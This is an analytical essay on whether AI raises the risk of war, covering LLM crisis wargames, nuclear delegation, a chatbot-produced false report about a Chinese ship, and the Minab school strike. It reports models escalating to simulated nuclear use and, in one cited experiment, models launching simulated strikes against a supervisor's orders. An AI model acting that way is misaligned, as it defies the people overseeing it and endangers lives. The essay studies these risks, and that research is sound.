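A leader with ten minutes to judge a warning might be tempted to ask a machine what to do. This would probably be a large language model, a program like ChatGPT or Claude that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers. Researchers have tested how such models behave in a crisis by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known of these experiments is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The New York Post called the models "bloodthirsty" in a headline, and the AI Frontiers commentary reported that they "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", though that figure is a share of games rather than of decisions.

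### What the 95% counts

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed countries resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

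The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. Returning to the starting positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side took an action scored 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The exception seems to be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear warning. Fewer games may have included an actual nuclear strike, because in two of the actions above 450, scored 850 and 950, a country threatens the enemy's cities but does not yet strike them. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering using the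 weapons, in 95% of games.

Such drastic moves were a small share of the total. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above after which the rival had another turn. Even if both players had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 660 moves, or 11%.

| Model | Nuclear signals or higher | 450 or higher | Threats to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
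| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages show the share of games in which each model reached each level at least once. The last column represents three cases of all-out nuclear war, two of which were accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more drastic one to imitate technical failures and miscommunication, and this happened twice to GPT-5.2 after it had chosen something short of all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

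The game's rules help explain why the models escalated so far. The player who took the more drastic action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use a small one first.

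Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, Payne told the models that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate" and that waiting meant certain destruction. A human officer who believed that briefing might also have launched.

The rules do not fully explain the models' behavior. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 also reached 450 in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. The deadline games involved different crises, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference. Still, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

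### Are people more cautious?

Payne's experiment cannot show whether language models escalate more than people, because it had no human players. He points out that nuclear use in his games was very common by historical standards, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders may lose their families and countries in a nuclear war. Players in a game, whether models or people, face no such loss, so the fair comparison is between models and people playing the same game.

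In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams playing the same crisis. The experts and the models agreed considerably at a high level but differed in their individual actions and strategic tendencies. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend on the scenario and the choice of model.

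The same study found that the models were poor at imitating disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the simulated team did. In a real cabinet, a pacifist might persuade the others to wait.

This is the most direct evidence on whether models escalate more than people, and it somewhat supports the claim that they do. But the scenario had no nuclear options, and developers have since replaced the models involved. Combining its human comparison with Payne's 95% therefore wouldn't show that today's models are far more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons.

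### How much depends on the instructions

An earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) started much of the concern about escalation. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), one model at a time played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each simulation ten times.

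All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the game around Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried simple changes, such as lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and making the model write out its reasoning about de-escalation before it acted.

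| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write about balancing aims and risks first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, there were about six nuclear attacks across the ten runs. When the model had to write about de-escalation first, there were none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made much less difference, cutting the average score by 8%.

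Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are too narrow to support this, since they tested one model in one scenario that began without a crisis. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that met all its neighbour's demands would have scored well. But their results do show that whoever writes a model's instructions can greatly change how much it escalates. This fits the view that conflict has human causes, though it is not entirely reassuring, because an official who wanted war could presumably make a model escalate more as easily as Elbaum and Panter made it escalate less.

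*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts about a crisis make a model more likely to favor invasion. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, some closely resembling Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022, and varied seven facts in each, which gave 640 versions. He then asked GPT-4o-mini 100 times per version whether it would order an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answers averaged 35.

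| Fact in the briefing | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| 65% of the public supports the war, not 25% | +26 |
| Chance of a quick victory is at least 70%, not 30% or less | +23 |
| International condemnation is universal, not limited | −9 |
| At least 10,000 of the invader's soldiers die, not 1,000 or fewer | −8 |
| The economy shrinks by at least 5%, not 2% or less | −7 |
| At least 10,000 civilians die, not 5,000 or fewer | −6 |
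| The opportunity to invade will soon close | +1 |

The size of each effect depends on the size of the change that produced it. Chupilkin more than doubled public support, while the civilian death toll might only have risen from 5,000 to 10,000. A jump to a million deaths might have mattered much more, so the results don't show that the model gives opinion polls more weight than human lives.

The models also differed from one another. When Chupilkin gave one of the scenarios to four other models, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The closing opportunity barely affected GPT-4o-mini's score but raised Claude's by 19 points. Acting before an opportunity closes is the reasoning behind a preventive war, so a government worried about its own decline could get very different advice depending on which model it used.

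### What these games can show

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, used newer models and simpler questions. The researchers, in a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. They varied the country each model advised and the wording of the scenario, and asked each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

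Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. This study and Payne's both included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models alone doesn't explain the difference between 2% and 95%.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose two models each choose a nuclear strike in 2% of their decisions. In a game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's tournament, they make 32 decisions between them, and the chance of at least one strike is 48% (1 − 0.98^32). The rest may come from Payne's rules and deadlines, or from how each move provoked the next.

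Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this difference bias, because some of it may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies.

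According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The list of options also limits what a study can find. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and asked for alternatives, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original questions had offered only cooperating or refusing. In the escalation questions, the models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers.

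All these experiments measure what a particular model does with particular instructions, options and rules. They cannot give the probability of war, which also depends on how often such crises occur, whether a government would consult a model during one, and whether the government would follow the model's recommendation. If leaders never let a model influence a nuclear decision, even a model that always recommended a strike would not add to the risk.

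### Would a government hand over the launch decision?

The AI Frontiers commentator argues that no government will ever let a language model decide. His first reason is technical. An enemy might fool a model with false data, such as doctored satellite images, and there is no record of past nuclear wars for a model to learn from. Models may also disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These are good reasons not to delegate the decision, but they will only stop leaders who know about them and believe them.

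He also points to the laws and agreements that call for human control, though he accepts that governments can change or ignore them. He puts more weight on the character of politicians, arguing that people who have fought their way to the top of a government trust their own judgement and would never give up the most important decision of their lives. Dictators would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. An elected leader who proposed handing the decision to a machine would face a public outcry.

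He also thinks armed forces have little need for AI here. It is useful for finding a missile launcher that moves every hour, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance.

This account is persuasive for a leader who expects to survive and stay in contact with his forces, but less persuasive for one who expects the enemy's first missile to kill him.

### The Soviet dead hand

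The Soviet Union prepared for that possibility with a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the dead hand. The American journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to retaliate. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. By Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

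Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. By Hoffman's description, it is only a partial precedent, because machines checked whether the conditions for retaliation had been met but people still had to launch the rockets. The Soviet planners' refusal to automate that last step supports the AI Frontiers commentator's view, because even a government terrified of a surprise attack kept officers in the system.

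But Perimeter also shows a gap in his argument about power. A leader loses no power by deciding what should happen after his death, and he may gain some protection while he is alive. Suppose a rival thinks a surprise attack has an 80% chance of killing the leadership before it can order retaliation, leaving a 20% chance of retaliation. A backup system that would work in 90% of the cases in which the leaders die raises that chance to 92% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), which makes a surprise attack much less attractive.

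This works as a deterrent only if the rival knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Its main benefit may have been to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who is sure that his forces will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning. But such a system could also start a war by mistake if its sensors mistook an earthquake or an accidental explosion for an attack during a breakdown in communications.

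Governments with small arsenals and powerful enemies are probably the most tempted to automate nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire, and it isn't evidence that North Korea has given AI any role. But it shows that a dictator who guards his power closely can still arrange for a launch without his final decision.

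Automation might also make a threat easier to believe. A rival may doubt that a leader would order a strike that invited his own country's destruction, but an automated system would launch it without a human decision. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. A government would lose this advantage if it let a person stop the strike.

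An automatic launch doesn't require a language model, or even modern AI. Simple sensors and fixed rules could trigger one, and engineers would find them easier to check. So the commentator is probably right that governments are unlikely to let something like ChatGPT launch nuclear weapons. His claim that no government ever will is harder to defend, because it depends on the choices of every future nuclear-armed government, including those that fear they are about to lose a war.

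### Advice without delegation

The commentator also says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems likely, but advice can influence leaders without going against their judgement. Suppose a president asks for options after an enemy sinks a warship. A staff officer asks a model for ideas, tidies up the answer and presents a naval blockade, an air strike and a nuclear threat. The president rejects the nuclear threat as reckless and chooses the air strike, which looks moderate by comparison. He has made the decision himself, but he may not know that a model suggested the options.

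Elbaum and Panter report that developers are already working on language models to help senior officials plan for different scenarios and prepare possible courses of action. In their example, an officer at the American military headquarters in Europe asks a model how to deter Russia after unexpected troop movements.

Instability would be hard to notice. A model might advise one officer to make a nuclear threat and, a minute later, advise a colleague who asked the same question to send a diplomatic protest. Unless they compared answers, each could mistake a random variation for the model's consistent recommendation. Asking the question several times would reveal the problem, though officers in a hurry might not think to do it.

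Leaving out a good option may be as harmful as suggesting a dangerous one. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The models in Payne's games never chose a concession of any kind, although conceding in those games usually meant losing ground. If a model advising a real government did the same, it could omit the most useful proposal, and the officials making the decision might never think of it.

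## What goes wrong when people make military decisions with AI's help?

Two errors during the 2026 war with Iran show what can happen when people make the final decision but software helps prepare it. Unnamed officials said a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An outdated military record and a rushed review preceded a missile strike that killed more than a hundred children at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Nobody has shown that a machine decided to attack in either case.

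### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The error began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave this to a chatbot, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, which summarized CNN's investigation. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret intelligence from intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

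Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials treated the result as regular intelligence and began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They stopped the operation after finding that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Neither Ynet nor Hindustan Times explains who asked for the closer look or why, which matters because a routine check would be more reassuring than one officer's hunch.

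The analyst's second use of AI, to put the chatbot's answer into the usual format, may have done as much harm as the first. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, but the formatted version looked like the work of a trained person who had weighed the sources. The officers planning to board the ship apparently didn't know a computer was involved, so they couldn't doubt it as Stanislav Petrov doubted his in 1983.

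This whole account depends on sources CNN did not name. Ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to four sources, while Hindustan Times attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four and the armed boarding party to two. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

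The judgement that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source. It is partly a prediction about what China would have done, which nobody can check. Someone might have fired a shot, or the Chinese crew might have let the Americans search the ship, in which case the Americans would presumably have found no nuclear parts and left.

In 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. China was furious, but there was no war. The case shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that a boarding in 2026 would have ended as quietly, because China's navy is now far stronger and the United States was already fighting in the region. If CNN's sources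 are right, its account is good evidence of a serious risk of a crisis, but not of how close the two countries came to war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which draws on the New York Times, gives 175 dead, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not possess.

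Many critics suspected AI within days of the strike, but Kevin T. Baker argued in The Guardian that the public was wrong to suspect a chatbot. He attributed the strike to an outdated database and a very fast targeting process. The database listed the site as a military compound, nobody corrected it, and the process gave people too little time to notice the error.

There is strong evidence that the record was outdated. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not update the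 database.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a conclusion close to Baker's after speaking to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning planners chose it in advance, and was probably on a list the United States had built over decades. Human reviewers would normally have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

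American forces have made a similar mistake without modern AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The US government said that the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept that explanation, but it did not go to war.

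### How much time did anyone have?

Baker illustrated the time pressure with a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work, each has 72 seconds per decision.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army developed the Maven Smart System, reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. It also reports that army leaders then hoped units could choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour.

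A reviewer with seventy-two seconds may notice a football pitch beside a supposed barracks if the right photograph is on the screen, but won't have time to find out whether another office corrected the record years ago.

But 1,000 an hour was a goal, not a measurement from Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had divided those targets among themselves, each person would have had about 29 minutes per target. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab, because staff had prepared many targets before the war, rejected others, and may have numbered far more than 20.

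The number of targets matters even if the software makes each decision more accurate. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. Suppose an army used to strike 100 targets a day, 2% of them by mistake, and with new software strikes 1,000 a day, 1% of them by mistake. Its error rate has halved, but its daily mistakes have risen from two to ten. These rates are invented because nobody has published real ones. Albergotti can therefore be right that AI might avoid mistakes people make, and also right to worry that automation could produce deadly errors at scale.

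### What investigators reportedly found

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the United States opened a formal investigation in March. Early findings described in the New York Times supported the database explanation, indicating that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

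In July CNN reported that commanders had bypassed database warnings that information about some targets was severely out of date, and had approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. A summary in Libnanews (2026) attributes the claim to three people familiar with the decisions. If they are right, some of the information needed to prevent the school strike did reach the people in charge.

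In September, officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that several preventable lapses had combined, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. They said the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for checking targets. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to catch old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm had reviewed the site.

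That last failure came after the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (The Intercept, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. More staff might still have missed the school, but a specialist whose job was to look for civilians would have had more reason to question the record than an officer trying to finish a list.

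Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the changes, the tools have already found some anomalies.

The new tools suggest that an automatic check was feasible and that somebody could have asked for one before the war, though they do not show that the old software malfunctioned. Their value will depend on the data they can access. A tool that compares satellite images might have detected the football pitch, but one that searches only connected databases would still have missed the analyst's 2019 note.

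These accounts all came out before the official report, which the Pentagon had not released by October 2026. Officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times, although people familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for months. In September, a fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This finding concerns American conduct under the law of war, so it does not settle how much the software contributed.

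The later reporting supports Baker on the database and the speed of the process, but it makes AI harder to dismiss than his argument suggests. Maven was part of the fast process he blames, and some of the people using it apparently stopped checking things because they thought Maven would check them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that Central Command also used Claude through Maven. However, no published evidence links Claude to the choice of the school, and the compound had probably been on a target list since long before Claude existed.

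### Automation bias

The analyst and the Central Command staff seem to have shown different forms of automation bias. The analyst accepted a machine's wrong answer, and the staff assumed nothing was wrong because a machine had not flagged a problem.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that a computer aid that was usually right made people much worse at catching the events it missed. Students watched instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the aid and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, 59% of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those who had only the instruments.

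In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied when people accept a machine's answer. They asked 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could see a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one because the AI suggested it is automation bias, while ignoring good advice because it came from an AI is the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion.

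People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People's decisions also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in their own ability and how the AI system was described.

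If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to accept its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a command post. Veteran intelligence officials also complained to CNN that younger analysts used to AI tools may trust them too readily. The result doesn't settle that complaint, because an analyst can use a chatbot every day without learning much about how it fails.

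Training would help the analyst more than the officers who received the report, because the officers could not discount the chatbot's answer unless they knew it came from a chatbot.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war, which offers a broader explanation of why such failures may become more important. They start from the idea that today's AI is an inexpensive way to make predictions, which they define as filling in missing information. Examples include working out from a photograph whether a building is a barracks, or from a manifest what is in a container.

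A decision requires data and judgement as well as prediction. Judgement here means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians an attack can justify, or whether stopping a shipment is worth a quarrel with China. When petrol gets cheaper, people use more of it and cars become more valuable. Similarly, when AI makes prediction easier, people use more of it, and good data and sound judgement become more valuable. An army that can examine ten times as many possible targets needs ten times as many reliable records, and has to decide ten times as often whether an attack is worthwhile.

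Goldfarb and Lindsay use data and judgement to sort the situations in which armed forces might turn to AI.

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Automation can work well | People and machines should work together |
| Poor data | Automation is premature | People should decide |

Minab belongs in the lower left of the table. The judgement was clear, since everyone involved would have agreed that a barracks was a target and a school was not, but the record was wrong. The ship belongs in the lower right. The intelligence was uncertain, and whether to put armed Americans on a Chinese ship during another war would have been a hard political choice even if the report had been right about the cargo.

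Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes human judgement more important, but that doesn't mean armed forces will leave more time for it or hire more people to exercise it. In the ship case, people did exercise it, but only after the aircraft had taken off. Before Minab, the Pentagon cut the staff who might have exercised it. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data that AI relies on, so a future false manifest might be a deliberate forgery.

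### Fighting a war and starting one

The strike on Minab was an error in a war that the United States had already chosen to fight, so it can't help explain why that war began, however much AI contributed to the error. An error like this could still prolong or widen a war, for example by making people want revenge, but it is mainly evidence about how armies fight. The ship is more relevant to the causes of war, since an error there could have brought in a country that was not fighting.

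Toni Erskine, of the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, of Harvard, edited a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* on AI and the decision to go to war. They argue that most debate about military AI concerns weapons and battlefield conduct, and that AI's influence on whether to use force at all has received too little attention. AI systems might influence that decision by responding to an attack automatically or by advising the people who decide.

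Erskine and Miller have four main concerns. Machines may displace human judgement in ways that lead to unintended escalation. Automation bias may discourage leaders from using their own expertise, so that they gradually lose it. The public may not accept a decision for war if nobody can explain how a system reached its conclusion. And AI may change how governments are organised, including who has influence over the decision.

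The ship is an example of the last of these. Starting a war normally involves a president, his advisers and perhaps a legislature, with time to argue. Intercepting a ship during an existing campaign can look like an ordinary operation, even though it could also start a war. An analyst using a chatbot nearly put that choice to people who may not have seen it as a decision about war with China. Whether senior political leaders knew of the plan is therefore as important as what the chatbot wrote.

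### How each side reads the two cases

A defender of the human-causes view can point to people at every stage. An analyst sent out an answer without checking it adequately. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised in January to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to AI, and officials told CNN that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. At Minab, people failed to update a record, cut the staff who protect civilians and ordered an enormous first-day attack. People also stopped the boarding. On this view, careless institutions were to blame in both cases, and better software could even have saved the children.

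Supporters of the escalation view can answer that nobody involved wanted to kill schoolchildren or confront China over a harmless cargo. The danger rose without any change in motives, as it did in the false alarm of 1983. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and supporters can add that the speed of the Minab process was not a separate human failing, because Maven made it possible.

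Neither case involved an autonomous weapon or machines reacting to each other, so they offer little support for fears of a flash war. They fit better with explanations of war that emphasise false beliefs. If CNN's sources are right, the ship case suggests that AI can add to the risk of war simply by giving a cautious government a convincing but wrong idea.

How much AI added depends on what would have happened without it, and several facts would help to settle that.

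| What is not publicly known | Would favour the human-causes view | Would favour the escalation view |
|---|---|---|
| What the ship's manifest suggested by itself | Analysts without a chatbot would also have suspected nuclear parts | The suspicion came only from the chatbot |
| How the false report got through | Someone ignored a check that would have caught it | It passed the usual checks because it looked like an analyst's work |
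| Why the first-day target list was so long | Leaders would have demanded as many strikes without Maven | Leaders chose the number because Maven could supply the targets |
| What happened to warnings about old data | Commanders read them and went ahead | Staff assumed that Maven had dealt with them |

At Minab, the length of the target list may have mattered more than the time spent reviewing the school. Reviewers had missed the error for years when they were in no hurry, so another hour of review might not have helped. But if the United States could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, the strike on the compound might have come later. Children were at school that morning because the war had only just begun, so a strike a week later could have hit an empty building.

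The military could test AI's effect in the ship case fairly cheaply. It could give the original intelligence to two groups of analysts who do not know about the case, let only one group use the chatbot, and count how many in each group report nuclear parts. It could also give the finished report to two groups of officers, tell only one group that AI had helped to write it, and compare how many in each group would send the aircraft.

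## Could AI lead governments to choose war by changing the balance of power?

The chatbot's report on the Chinese ship was dangerous because it was wrong. AI that works as its makers hoped could also lead to war, if a government expects it to make a rival's army and economy much stronger. Leaders could then decide to fight before the rival gains that strength, even if no machine fires a shot or gives anyone bad advice. The human-causes view and the escalation view nearly agree in this case, because people choose the war, but a change in technology is their reason.

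### A war to stop a rival getting stronger

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to its owner this year and 4 over all later years combined. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and each side would have an even chance of winning today. A is building AI systems that will raise its chance to 0.8 by next year.

If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning a territory worth 5 in total, so war is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4 to B. If B waits, it can get at most 1 this year, which is the whole of this year's benefit. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B, so B will have to accept an offer of 0.7 from A. Waiting therefore gives B at most 1.7, so B attacks now even if A offers to concede all of this year's benefit.

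| A's chance of winning next year | What B gets by fighting now | The most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Peace is possible |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | B fights |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | B fights |

A can make up for B's future losses with concessions today only below the turning point of 0.625, because above it A has too little to give.

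A doesn't want this war either. It would gladly promise B 1.5 of the later benefit, which would give each side 2.5 in total, more than either expects from fighting. But B knows that A could break its promise next year and offer 0.7. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of war, with AI causing the shift in power.

The example assumes that a war permanently settles who owns the territory, and that A will later leave B only what B could get by fighting. It also assumes that B can't stop A's programme without going to war. If B expected to copy A's systems within months, A's advantage would be too brief to be worth a war.

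B might choose war even if it is unsure that the AI will work. Suppose B thinks the AI will either raise A's chance of winning to 0.8 or make no difference. Waiting is worth 1.7 to B in the first case and 2.9 in the second, so B does better by fighting if it puts the probability of the first case above about 42%. B could therefore start a war over systems that turn out to be useless. Because B acts on its beliefs about A's AI, a laboratory's exaggerated claims could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

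### Six ways to a war

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak listed preventive war as one of six pathways in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025).

| Pathway | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | Leaders with a new advantage see new opportunities for aggression |
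| Preventive war | Leaders attack before a rival gains a large advantage |
| Lower costs of aggression | War seems to require fewer deaths and less money, so leaders are readier to start one |
| Upheaval at home | AI disrupts the economy, and leaders direct public anger at a foreign enemy |
| Accidental actions | AI takes military action that nobody intended and starts or worsens a crisis |
| Distorted decisions | Decision-support systems give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice |

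People decide to fight in all but one of these pathways. The exception is accidental action, and even then leaders would have to decide how to respond. The list therefore supports the human-causes view that people start wars, but it also gives six reasons to study how AI affects those people.

A shift in the balance of power isn't enough by itself to cause a war. If governments A and B can both see that A has become stronger, A will demand more and B can give it more. War becomes more likely when B doesn't believe that A is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI makes such disagreements more likely, because nobody can count it the way analysts count aircraft or missiles, and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. They add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect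 to win.

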